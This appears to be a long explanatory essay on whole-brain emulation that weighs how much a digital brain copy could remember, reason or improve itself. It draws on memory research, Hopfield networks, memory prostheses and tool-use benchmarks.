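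Those signals are noisy. Suppose a synapse passes on only one in ten of the spikes that reach it. Bartol and colleagues calculate that it would take about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second, to average out the randomness to the precision they measured. A computer can store the strength of that synapse to any number of decimal places, but in a faithful emulation the next neuron still receives the noisy signal.

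The smallest estimate comes from testing people. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect even vague memories. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer often compared them with people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or clever guesses. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning it. The rate was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, which over a lifetime comes to somewhat over 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes at most. Merkle thought this estimate was probably right only to within a factor of ten.

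Tests of picture memory provide a check on this rate. Landauer's model assigns each picture a random code, just long enough that people would confuse pictures as often as they do in tests. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* describes a study in which adults chose the right picture 93 percent of the time, which requires a code of 13.8 bits. In an older experiment described by the psychologist Lionel Standing, people saw 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each and later picked the right one from a pair about 90 percent of the time. The model gives about 13.5 bits per photograph, or 1.4 to 2.7 bits a second, which is close to Landauer's figure.

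Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much information an adult needs to know to speak English. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million are for the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms. That would be about 1 percent of Landauer's total. They also note that Landauer's estimate drew a detailed critique. Landauer explained what he meant by the number in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

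The description of a brain is about 17 million times as large as what its owner can be shown to remember. The computer running a brain copy would hold petabytes, but the copy would still remember only a few hundred megabytes. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom argues that a machine brain could store vastly more than a billion bits, since even a cheap smartphone does. That may be true of a machine designed for the purpose.

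### Why free disk space does not help

A small artificial network shows why. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a model in which every neuron connects to every other and is either on (+1) or off (−1). A memory is a pattern of ons and offs across all N neurons. To store a set of patterns, one gives the connection between neurons i and j the strength

w_ij = (1/N) × the sum of x_i x_j over all the patterns,

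where x_i is the state of neuron i in a pattern. Two neurons that usually agree get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. To recall a memory, one sets the neurons to a damaged version of it. Each neuron then adds up the signals from the others, weighted by the connections, and switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. After a few rounds, the network normally settles into the complete pattern.

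All the patterns are stored in the same connections, so they interfere with each other. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of 1. The other patterns add a random push with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns. A neuron switches to the wrong state when the random push is away from the correct state and stronger than 1.

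| Random patterns stored in 1,000 neurons | Size of the random push | Neurons that go wrong in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | Almost none |
| 138 | 0.37 | About 4 |
| 200 | 0.45 | About 13 |

Each wrong neuron then sends wrong signals to all the others. Up to about 138 patterns, or 0.138N, the errors stop spreading and the network settles with fewer than 2 percent of its neurons wrong. Beyond that, the errors multiply until the network's state hardly resembles the memory it started from. Adding a few patterns too many therefore corrupts all of them, old and new.

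Adding a terabyte of disk space to the computer running this network would not change the number of patterns it can recall, because the disk is not part of the network's equations. Storing the connections with more decimal places would hardly help either, since the errors come from the other memories, not from rounding.

*Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) describes two ways to measure a network's memory capacity, by counting patterns or by counting bits per synapse. A network of 1,000 neurons with 499,500 connections takes up 2 megabytes if the computer uses 32 bits for each connection. At its limit, it stores 138 patterns of 1,000 bits, or about 17 kilobytes. More than 99 percent of the data describing the network therefore adds nothing to what it can recall, and that space can't hold more memories. This may partly explain the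 gap between the petabytes needed to describe a brain and the megabytes its owner remembers.

Making the network remember more means redesigning it, either with more neurons or with a better learning rule. A network of 2,000 neurons can hold about 276 patterns, though it needs four times as many connections. With a better learning rule, a network of this sort can store at most about 2N random patterns, more than ten times as many as with Hopfield's rule.

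Unlike a Hopfield network, a brain has mostly silent neurons, memories that are not random, and many regions that learn in different ways, so multiplying 86 billion neurons by 0.138 doesn't give the number of things a person can remember. Brains also don't suddenly lose everything when they learn one fact too many. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, explain that if synapses have a limited number of possible strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. The network then keeps learning and gradually forgets, as people do. Its capacity still depends on its neurons, synapses and learning rule.

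### Frozen emulations

The simplest emulation to build would have no learning rule. It would calculate how each neuron responds to its inputs but leave every connection as it was when scanned. Zanichelli and colleagues do not include plasticity, the changes in synapses by which a brain learns, in their list of what a minimal brain emulation needs. Most demonstrations so far leave it out too. BAAIWorm, for example, simulates 136 of a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons, together with its body. The simulated worm wriggles much as a real one does, but it cannot learn.

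A frozen emulation would have the flawless memory that Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy promised only in the sense that nothing could weaken or overwrite what the person knew on the day of the scan. The emulation could not add to that knowledge. It could keep a telephone number in mind only while the neurons involved stayed active. Even ordinary behaviour might go wrong after a few minutes, because the emulation's synapses would not adjust constantly as a living brain's do. It might answer a short question in its field, but it could not spend a month on a research problem, because it would forget each day's work.

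To build an emulation that learns, researchers need to know how synapses change, and the slower the change, the less they know about it. Over milliseconds, neurons follow equations that experiments have confirmed for decades. Over seconds, synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Over minutes and hours, they undergo longer-lasting changes, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. These slow changes depend on chains of chemical reactions, gene activity and the production of new proteins.

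Changes in synapses are hard to observe. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse work only on dead tissue, so they show each brain at only one moment. Researchers can measure the same neurons repeatedly in a dish, but not under the normal cycle of waking and sleep. Existing models of plasticity reproduce how a synapse changes when an experimenter stimulates it in a standard way, but nobody knows whether they also work for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

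Modellers need a large dataset showing how a neuron's state changes over a period of hours, depending on its type, its starting state and the signals it receives. A laboratory would collect the data by growing neurons, stimulating them and then destroying them to measure their chemistry. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature. Simulating the chemistry instead would currently cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement, although better software could change that. These costs may not recur for each person, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which the wiring changes.

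Mistakes in these rules might be hard to notice at first. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, so the basic signalling seems robust, but learning is more delicate. Tranquillisers such as Valium impair memory formation, as does a bad night's sleep, and changing a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on a long course of some drug. Small errors can also compound. If a faulty rule strengthened a group of synapses by 0.1 percent a day, and nothing corrected it, they would be 44 percent stronger after a year.

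### What an exceptional memory is worth

Suppose engineers solved all this and then gave the copy a much better memory than the original's. A few people already remember far more than the rest of us, so we can look at what such a memory does for them. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. When researchers asked one woman about 19 October 1987, she immediately said that it was a Monday, and that the stock market crashed and the cellist Jacqueline du Pré died that day. When researchers can check such details, 97 percent are correct.

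*False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people with exceptional memory of their own lives are immune to false memories. It compared 20 of them, who had all passed very hard quizzes about dates, with 38 people of similar age and the same mix of sexes. Everyone studied 20 lists of 15 related words. They also watched two slideshows about crimes and then read accounts of them that contained six false details. Finally, the researchers asked whether they had seen film of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001, although no such film exists.

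| Test | Superior memory | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly recognised words from the lists | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Falsely recognised the related word | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| False details accepted, out of six | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Said in a questionnaire that they had seen the crash film | 20% | 29% |
| Still said so in an interview | 10% | 18% |

The people with superior memories recognised somewhat more of the real words but fell for the false ones just as often. They accepted more of the false details about the crimes, perhaps because they became more absorbed in reading the misleading accounts. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes when asked whether they had seen those details in the photographs. The difference over the crash film came down to 4 people against 11, and the groups were too small to show whether it was real. But Patihis and colleagues found no one in the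 superior group who was immune to every kind of distortion. They concluded that these people also rebuild their memories, but from better material.

In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (2026), Warner, Frank and colleagues gave a large group of people the word-list test and several tests of memory for distinguishing details. Those who remembered details better recalled more of the real words and fewer false ones. An engineer might therefore reduce a copy's errors by making its memories more distinct, although a long and accurate record of one's own life evidently doesn't reduce them by itself.

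Such a record doesn't make people cleverer either. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies and found that people with HSAM generally had intelligence in the normal range. Their creative and critical thinking were also ordinary. AJ, the first person with HSAM whom researchers described, called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Many of the others have obsessive tendencies, though nobody knows whether the memory causes these tendencies.

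These people are an imperfect test of what a better memory would do for an emulated researcher, because they remember their own lives but are mostly average at learning other things. A chemist would presumably gain more from remembering every paper she had read than from remembering everyday events. Still, the evidence is against the idea that better recall brings better thinking.

### Working memory and reasoning

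Working memory, the four or five items that a person can hold in mind at once, has a stronger connection with intelligence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with a larger working memory tend to reason better, and the correlation is fairly strong. Going from four items to eight raises the number of pairs that could affect each other from 6 to 28, so someone who could hold all eight in mind might notice connections that the rest of us have to work out on paper. Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory could intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people have to reason through slowly.

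However, the correlation doesn't prove that a bigger working memory would improve reasoning. Both may depend on something else, such as the ability to control one's attention. People who practise working-memory tasks get better at those tasks, but most studies find little or no improvement in their reasoning. Practice may only teach people tricks for the tasks without enlarging their working memory, so a real increase might still help.

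Copying a brain does not increase its working memory. Working memory depends on groups of neurons that keep a pattern going for a few seconds and on other groups that control which items stay, so an engineer can't expand it from four items to five by adding a slot. Scientists still disagree about why the limit is so low. Running the copy faster does not raise it, because items still fade after the same amount of subjective time. Better long-term memory doesn't seem to raise it either. Talbot and colleagues' review includes five studies that asked people with superior memories to repeat strings of digits, and in three of them these people did no better than average.

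### Ways to give a copy more memory

Apart from giving the copy files and databases, there are still some real ways to improve its own memory.

One way to improve an emulation's memory is to suppress decay. The number of receptors on a synapse fluctuates at random, and *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* explains that these fluctuations can erase what the synapse has stored unless the cell spends energy to counteract them. In an emulation, an engineer could switch them off. This is probably the easiest improvement, because it requires changing one known part of the model everywhere at once.

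It would not stop all forgetting, though. Some memories vanish because new ones overwrite them, and the only sure way to prevent that is to stop the copy from learning. Often the memory is still there and the person just can't find it, which is why a name may come back an hour after it was needed. Some forgetting is useful. People recall things more easily if they have used them often or recently, and those are generally the things they will need again. A copy that kept every memory equally accessible might have to search through many irrelevant ones to find the one it needed. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the randomness of unreliable synapses may be useful too, because it could save energy and prevent the brain from learning its past experiences too literally. Saving energy this way doesn't matter for an emulation, but the other benefit might.

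Another option is to add neurons, as Bostrom suggested. The Hopfield network shows why this could work in principle, but also why it would be difficult. Suppose we add 1,000 neurons to a network that has already learned 138 patterns. The old patterns include no values for the new neurons, so those neurons are useless until the network learns to include them. In the model, we can recalculate all the connections from a list of the original patterns, but nobody has such a list for a person's memories. New neurons in an emulated brain would need suitable connections to thousands of others and would have to become useful through experience, and they might disturb existing memories in the meantime. A brain with 10 percent more neurons and synapses would also need about 2,000 more H100-equivalents, which would cost $4,000 an hour at the prices used earlier.

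Snapshots preserve memories without changing the brain. An operator who saved the copy last year can restart that snapshot and ask what it knew then. This would work even for memories that the current copy has permanently lost. Psychologists disagree, for example, about what happens when misleading information distorts someone's memory of an event. As *Time in mind* explains, the new information may destroy the original memory, or both may persist, with the false one easier to recall. In either case, a snapshot taken before the copy received the misleading information would still contain the original memory.

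But a restarted snapshot is a separate mind, so consulting it is more like asking a former colleague than remembering something. At $40,000 an hour, a 15-minute consultation would cost $10,000. The snapshot could also misremember the event, as a person could.

Moving the memory itself into the current copy would be much harder. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a mathematical study of Hopfield networks, found that groups of synapses can jointly carry information that the individual synapses do not, so one could not find a memory by checking synapses one at a time. Learning also changes a synapse from its existing state. A blog post called *Mind uploading and continuity* points out that once two copies have had different experiences, the same change may mean different things in each. It suggests recording everything one copy sees and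 hears and playing it to the other. This might work, but the second copy would have to sit through the whole experience.

### Very old emulations

Fast copies might live long enough to go mad or stop learning after centuries of experience, a problem that Hanson raised. At five times human speed, a copy would take a century to live through 500 years, so the first emulations would not face this problem for a long time. At a hundred times human speed, a copy would live through 500 years in five.

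Hanson based this on ordinary software, which can reach limits that its makers did not plan for, and had no evidence about brains. A copy might not run out of room. At two bits a second for 16 hours a day, it would take in about 2.6 gigabytes in 500 years, a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate of what its synapses could store. That comparison proves little, though, because interference can set a much lower limit, as it does in the Hopfield network. If new memories overwrite old ones, as Barrett and van Rossum describe, the copy might instead keep learning but forget its distant past, so a 500-year-old physicist could be fully up to date and remember nothing of her first career.

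Some of the decline that people suffer in old age would not affect her, because it comes from dying cells, damaged blood vessels and disease, which modellers could leave out. But small errors in the rules of plasticity would have much longer to build up. No brain has lived for 500 years, so researchers would have nothing to check the copy against.

If copies did lose the ability to learn, Hanson expected their owners to keep backups from below some critical age and train those instead. The owners would then give up whatever the copies had learned since the backup. For example, a backup made at age 200 could learn a new subject, but it would lack the later experience of a copy that had reached 500, which might by then be unable to learn anything else.

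## Exact recall and logic from attached software

A brain copy would still forget names and get sums wrong, even though it runs on a machine that can store a library and multiply without error. The atoms in a living person's neurons follow the laws of physics perfectly, even while that person is adding up a restaurant bill incorrectly. Replacing those atoms with a program that follows its own rules perfectly would not correct the mistake.

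### A six-digit multiplication

To multiply 483,627 by 759,184 in its head, a copy could use the usual school method, which is to multiply the first number by each digit of the second and add up the six resulting rows. This takes about 100 small steps, including 36 single-digit multiplications. The first two rows are 1,934,508 and 3,869,016. Even if the copy remembers the digits in groups, these rows make up six items, and it also has to remember the two original numbers and its place in the calculation. Its working memory holds only four or five items, as the original person's did. It would soon misremember a digit, such as recalling 508 as 506, and get the wrong answer.

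If the attempt takes ten minutes of mental life, the chips perform more than 10^20 operations, a large share of them multiplications. Any one of the chips could have worked out the answer, 367,161,880,368, in a few billionths of a second. But the chips are updating neurons, and the two six-digit numbers appear nowhere in those calculations. The numbers exist only as patterns of activity across many simulated neurons, and when the pattern for 508 drifts into the pattern for 506, the chips calculate the drift correctly. They round their results the same way every time, so if the copy were restarted from a snapshot with the same inputs and simulated noise, it would make the same slip at the same moment.

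Running on a computer doesn't make a copied brain better at logic, either. Many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, and therefore some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. A copy of someone who accepts this argument will accept it too, even though the chips running the copy contain billions of logic gates that work perfectly.

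People can calculate reliably if they use a careful method. Bostrom notes in his book that a person could in principle compute anything a computer can by carrying out the steps by hand. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter of the book, one commenter objected that people are too inaccurate for this, and another replied that one can organise a calculation so that occasional errors don't matter. The arithmetic supports the reply. If a multiplication takes 100 steps and each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If the copy does each step three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error per step falls to about 0.03 percent, and the multiplication succeeds 97 percent of the time. This method, which a person with a pencil can also use, triples the work and needs something to write on. It also doesn't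 correct errors the copy makes every time, such as believing that seven eights are 54.

### Calculators, search and proof checkers

The copy can still do exact work by using other programs. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom expects that many mental tasks would be far more efficient if fast step-by-step processing complemented the brain's ability to recognise patterns.

Ordinary software already provides much of this. A calculator makes the six-digit multiplication trivial. A file preserves the exact words of an article the copy read ten years ago, and a search program finds them. Proof checkers such as Lean help with logic. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. With a checker, a copy that often reasoned badly could still publish only valid proofs.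 It would still have to find those proofs and make sure the formal statement meant what it intended, which a checker cannot do for it.

Language models offer a test of how much such tools help, because they are also networks that run on exact hardware. The chips multiply a model's stored numbers correctly, apart from rounding, but the model's text can still contain a wrong sum or an invented date. In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined why small networks of this type fail at multiplying two four-digit numbers. Networks trained directly on questions and answers got fewer than 1 percent right. One that first practised writing out the intermediate steps, and then gradually learned to leave them out, got them all right. It succeeded without better chips, because it had learned a procedure that the others had not.

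Developers often test the same model, or close versions of it, with and without tools. OpenAI and Google published these results in 2025:

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 90%, in a version with web search |
| o3, a school mathematics competition (AIME 2025) | 88.9% | 98.4%, writing and running programs |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the same competition | 95% | 100%, running programs |
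| Gemini 3 Pro, expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 37.5% | 45.8%, with search and programs |

Search more than doubled the score on factual questions, where the answer is usually on some web page. Tools helped much less on the expert questions, because a model first has to work out what to look up or calculate. These models are old by now, but newer systems fit the same pattern in how they use proof checkers. A network that sometimes makes mistakes can produce flawless proofs if a checker rejects the flawed ones. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements from 2026 includes a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them also in Lean.

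A brain copy would probably benefit less than a language model from the same tools. A calculator's answer enters the model's input as text, and the model can use many pages of text at once. The copy would have to read the answer and remember it, and could misread a digit.

### From a virtual screen to a direct connection

The simplest way to give a copy these tools is to let it use a simulated computer. It needs a simulated body and surroundings anyway, so its builders could add a screen and a keyboard. They would need to know how light affects the simulated eye, but not how the brain represents ideas.

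Reading software's output on a screen may be less of a handicap than it sounds. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online discussion, quotes Bostrom's case against the idea that brain implants will soon give people perfect recall and fast arithmetic. The retina can already send nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex that is very good at extracting meaning from them. Landauer estimated that people retain only about two bits a second of what they study, so the eye's data rate is hardly what limits them. Bostrom argues that sending the brain more data would help little unless engineers also upgraded the parts that make sense of it. Those parts include almost the whole brain, so he concludes that upgrading them would in effect mean building a human-level AI.

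The brain sends information out much more slowly than it takes it in. A commenter in the same discussion puts the output rate at a few bits a second and suggests improving it first. A copy that could send a question without typing it would save several seconds each time. Another commenter guesses that a direct link to a chess program would make little difference in an ordinary game but would help in bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two. Most of an emulated scientist's work is more like the ordinary game.

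A learned interface would replace the screen and keyboard with direct links between a program and some of the simulated neurons. The builders would choose where to connect it and leave the brain to learn what the signals mean. Deaf people with cochlear implants similarly learn over months to understand speech from a couple of dozen electrodes, and nobody has to work out how their brains represent words. The copy would need working plasticity for this, so a frozen emulation could not learn to use the interface.

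Connecting a brain to software is much easier to try if the brain is a digital copy. Bostrom's other objections to implants were infection, bleeding, electrodes that move, and mental decline, and he cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than others on tests of attention and verbal memory. A copy needs no surgery, and engineers can read or change any of its simulated neurons. If an experiment goes badly, they can restore an earlier snapshot. Bostrom's doubt about whether the extra data would help still applies.

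The more ambitious plan is to wire a store of information into the memory system, so that a fact comes to mind as if the copy had remembered it. Engineers would then have to translate between the brain and the store themselves. They would have to recognise from the activity of the copy's neurons what it was trying to remember, find the right entry, and produce the activity that represents that entry in that particular brain. *SRG 4*, an earlier session of the reading group, covers Bostrom's point that each brain develops its own format for concepts. Copies of one person share a format at first, so engineers might do the work once and use it in all of them, until separate experiences made the copies too different.

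### What memory prostheses have achieved

The closest thing to such a store is a hippocampal memory prosthesis, which sends electrical pulses into the hippocampus to help it form memories. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (2018) lists its parts as a unit that records the activity of neurons, a processor that works out a response, and a stimulator, none of which stores memories.

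In the early experiments, researchers used a chemical to damage the connection between two areas of the rat hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, that normally work in sequence. A chip then recorded CA3, predicted how CA1 would have fired, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis* (2019), a rat with the chip succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in a task that required it to remember an earlier stimulus and choose a different one, compared with less than 50 percent without the chip. The chip predicted the activity of one group of neurons from that of another without anyone having to know what the signals meant, much as a brain emulation would.

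*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) reports that patterns taken from some rats improved memory in others that had not practised with the same delays. This is only tentative evidence that rats share a common code for memories, because all the animals did the same simple task, and the pulses may have helped the recipients to memorise whatever they were looking at, without supplying any content.

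In the first human trial, 8 patients with epilepsy or brain injuries did about 35 percent better on a picture-memory task when they received stimulation based on their own brain activity. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports this figure but cautions that nobody yet knows whether the effect holds in larger groups or other tasks. It also notes that stimulation at a high, fixed frequency, regardless of brain activity, often makes memory worse. *Neuroprosthetics* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated another part of the brain only when its activity showed that the person was failing to take something in. This improved later recall more consistently than stimulation given regardless of the person's state.

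None of these methods requires knowing what a particular memory is about. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested one that does in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Their subjects were 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers recorded neurons in each patient's hippocampus while the patient looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They then used a program to look for a firing pattern specific to each category in that patient. In a later session, they played one of these patterns back for four seconds as a new picture appeared. They tested the patients' memory of the pictures about 15 to 75 minutes later.

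If the patterns really meant "animal" or "tool", the matching pattern should have improved memory and the wrong one should not have. Of the 67 combinations of patient and category with enough data to analyse, matching patterns significantly improved memory in 9 and worsened it in 5. Patterns for the wrong category improved it in 7 and worsened it in 9. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small. Each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the matching pattern, so the experiment had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. With 67 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would also produce about three significant results. Roeder and colleagues conclude that their patterns were less specific than they had intended.

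Nearly all the improvement was in patients who had poor memories and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four patients with intact memories who received stimulation on both sides improved in any category. This matters because a copied researcher would presumably have a good memory already. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls the approach "still largely exploratory", because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works.

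These experiments are a harsh test because the researchers could reach only a few of the neurons involved, for a few days, in people who were ill. The stimulator in the study by Roeder and colleagues had at most 16 channels. An emulation's operators could record every neuron in the hippocampus and repeat an experiment thousands of times. They might avoid decoding by saving the complete pattern of activity during an experience and replaying it when a similar pattern occurred. But they would need to know which similarities matter, and the saved pattern might come to mean something else as the copy learned. They would also have to keep false matches rare so that the copy didn't keep recalling memories irrelevant to its work.

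### What the copy gains over a person with a computer

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, lists notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software among the ways to increase the effective intelligence of biological humans. A copy that uses the same software through a virtual screen gains nothing that the original person could not have had. Attached software supports the idea of an intelligence explosion only if the connection gives the copy abilities that a person using a laptop lacks.

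Access by association is the best candidate. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says that a machine brain could retrieve information much faster than a biological one. But fast retrieval helps only if the mind knows what to retrieve. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observes that computer memory is "flat", meaning it lacks the web of associations in human memory. A chemist who reads about a catalyst that fails in damp air may remember a talk about batteries with the same problem. She could not have searched for the talk, because she didn't know it was relevant until she remembered it. A wired-in store that made such connections across millions of articles would be a real advance.

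Software can provide part of this advantage without being connected to the brain. A program can follow what someone is reading and suggest related articles before the person asks. AI systems can find connections by meaning as well as by matching words, and both people and emulations can use them. The copy would gain only by having the suggestion occur to it as a thought instead of seeing it on a screen, and nobody has measured how much that would help.

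Hanson expected fast uploads to rely on computers less, because the computers would seem slower to them. At five times human speed, a two-second search feels like ten seconds, and an hour-long calculation takes five hours of the copy's time. At the 260-fold speed Hanson imagined, the search would feel like almost nine minutes. A calculator is so fast that this would hardly matter, but a long simulation or a large proof check could leave the copy idle for days. An operator could pause the copy until the result was ready, so that the answer seemed to arrive at once, but the project would still take just as long by the clock.

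Hanson also predicted that uploads on low wages would use fewer computer aids, because cheap labour tends to replace equipment. The first copies seem more likely to use more of them. When the hardware costs $40,000 an hour, a minute spent looking for a file costs nearly $700, so the owners would pay for any tool that saved the copy a little time.

One clear advantage of copying is that if an emulation spent a year learning to use a difficult interface, every copy made of it afterward would start with the skill.

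### Which biases tools could remove

Exact reasoning also requires freedom from bias. Sotala writes that a digital mind might overcome "most if not all" human biases by rewriting its own algorithms. One of his examples is the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Someone predicting how much a company will grow in five years may think only of how fast it has grown so far, and overlook reasons why that might not continue. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit this habit so that it checked the quick answer before accepting it.

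For a brain copy, this means finding the habit among trillions of synapses and changing it without damaging the judgements that depend on it. As Sotala says, such shortcuts often work well. Tools offer an easier way to correct some of the mistakes they cause. For example, suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. Many people think the chance is 95 percent. A calculator gives the correct answer immediately, if the copy notices that it needs to calculate.

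| Bias | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring how common something is | A probability calculator | The copy does not think of using it |
| Expecting projects to finish too soon | Records of similar projects | The copy decides that this project is different |
| Overconfidence | A score for its past predictions | It has too few predictions on the subject |
| Believing it knew the outcome all along | A dated record of what it predicted | It never wrote a prediction down |
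| Arguing for what it wants to believe | Opponents and independent checks | It searches only for support |

Sotala cites evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to thinking they knew the outcome all along. He infers that a shortage of mental processing power causes at least some bias. Tools could make up for part of that shortage.

Attached software helps much less against biases that serve a social purpose. Sotala describes the theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that benefit them whether or not the beliefs are true, such as exaggerated confidence in their own success, which helps them win allies. People may also react emotionally to an idea first and find reasons afterwards. A copy with a perfect search program would find those reasons faster. A proof checker would not prevent this, because the copy could start from a false assumption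 it likes and reach a false conclusion by valid steps.

Snapshots let an operator check a copy for bias in ways that are impossible with a living person. If a copy insists that it always expected an experiment to fail, the operator can restart a snapshot from before the experiment and ask it for a prediction. The operator can also give two copies the same evidence in a different order and compare their conclusions. Any disagreement means that the order influenced at least one of them. Copies that agree may both be right, or they may share a prejudice that the original person had.

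## Improving a mind that nobody understands

To improve the copied mind itself, rather than give it tools such as a calculator or a search program, someone has to change the program that runs it. Some changes require much more understanding than others.

### Cheaper, adjusted or redesigned

Programmers could start by making the emulation run on less computing power. They might find a more compact way to store synapses, for example, or a faster way to deliver spikes. They can do this without understanding how the mind works, as long as they know how the program works, and can check the result by comparing the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Such improvements can be enormous. Sotala cites a report by the US president's science advisers about a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for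 a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. An emulation probably has less room for improvement, because the computer still has to store every synapse that matters. Even so, a tenfold reduction in computing needs would allow 200 copies to run instead of 20, though none would be cleverer than the original.

Engineers could also adjust the brain in ways that scientists have already studied. Sotala and Shulman both suggest altering a copy to mimic the effects of a drug, an operation or a different gene. To imitate caffeine, an engineer would need to know that it blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes neurons less active, but wouldn't need to know how being more alert improves thinking. Simulated caffeine could act on one region only, and an operator could switch it off instantly. But the emulation would have to include adenosine receptors, which are missing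 from a model that reduces each synapse to a single strength.

The adjustments we know about have modest effects. Stimulants such as modafinil and Ritalin improve healthy people's test results only slightly. The best clue to the effect of extra neurons is brain size, which Sotala notes is correlated with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. In humans the correlation is perhaps 0.3, and a brain 10 percent larger than average is roughly one standard deviation above the mean. Taken at face value, these figures associate the extra 10 percent with 4 or 5 IQ points. But people with large brains had years to wire them while growing up, whereas a copy would have only just received its extra neurons.

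Redesigning how the copy thinks could achieve far more, but it requires understanding the brain's mechanisms. Sotala describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", a new brain region that would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, a copy with a codic cortex would directly see that two differently written programs do the same thing, which would greatly help it work on software. Nobody knows how to build this region. Engineers would have to learn how the visual cortex finds stable objects in changing light, work out the equivalent for code, and connect the result to the parts of the brain that plan and reason.

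### What a copy knows about itself

A digital copy of a person's brain would know no more about how it works than the person did. This is the obvious objection to the many stories in which an uploaded mind opens its own program, sees what is wrong and fixes it. A woman who can't explain how she recognises her sister's face still couldn't explain it after being uploaded. If she was a neuroscientist, she would know as much neuroscience as before.

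She could look at her own file, but it consists of numbers describing 170 trillion synapses, with no explanation of what any of them is for. At one synapse per second, without sleeping, she would need more than five million years to read it all. Software could find patterns much faster, but somebody would still have to work out what they meant.

The copy's main advantage is that it makes an excellent experimental subject, because researchers can change any neuron and then undo the change. This would probably speed up neuroscience a great deal. But human neuroscientists with access to the file could run the same experiments as copies could, so these discoveries would come from having a brain in a computer, regardless of who studied it.

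### Tangled code or a few simple principles

A copied brain would be easier to understand if it were built from separate parts that follow a few general rules. Robin Hanson doubted that the brain is built this way in exchanges in 2016 with Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire up part of the brain.

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asks us to imagine having only the object code of dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs. Object code is the instructions that the processor carries out, without the names and comments that programmers write for each other. It would be very hard to work out from these examples how to write a general financial program, and Hanson thought it would be just as hard to work out a generic human brain from scans of particular ones. He added that programmers try to reorganise old software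 to make it adaptable again, with limited success.

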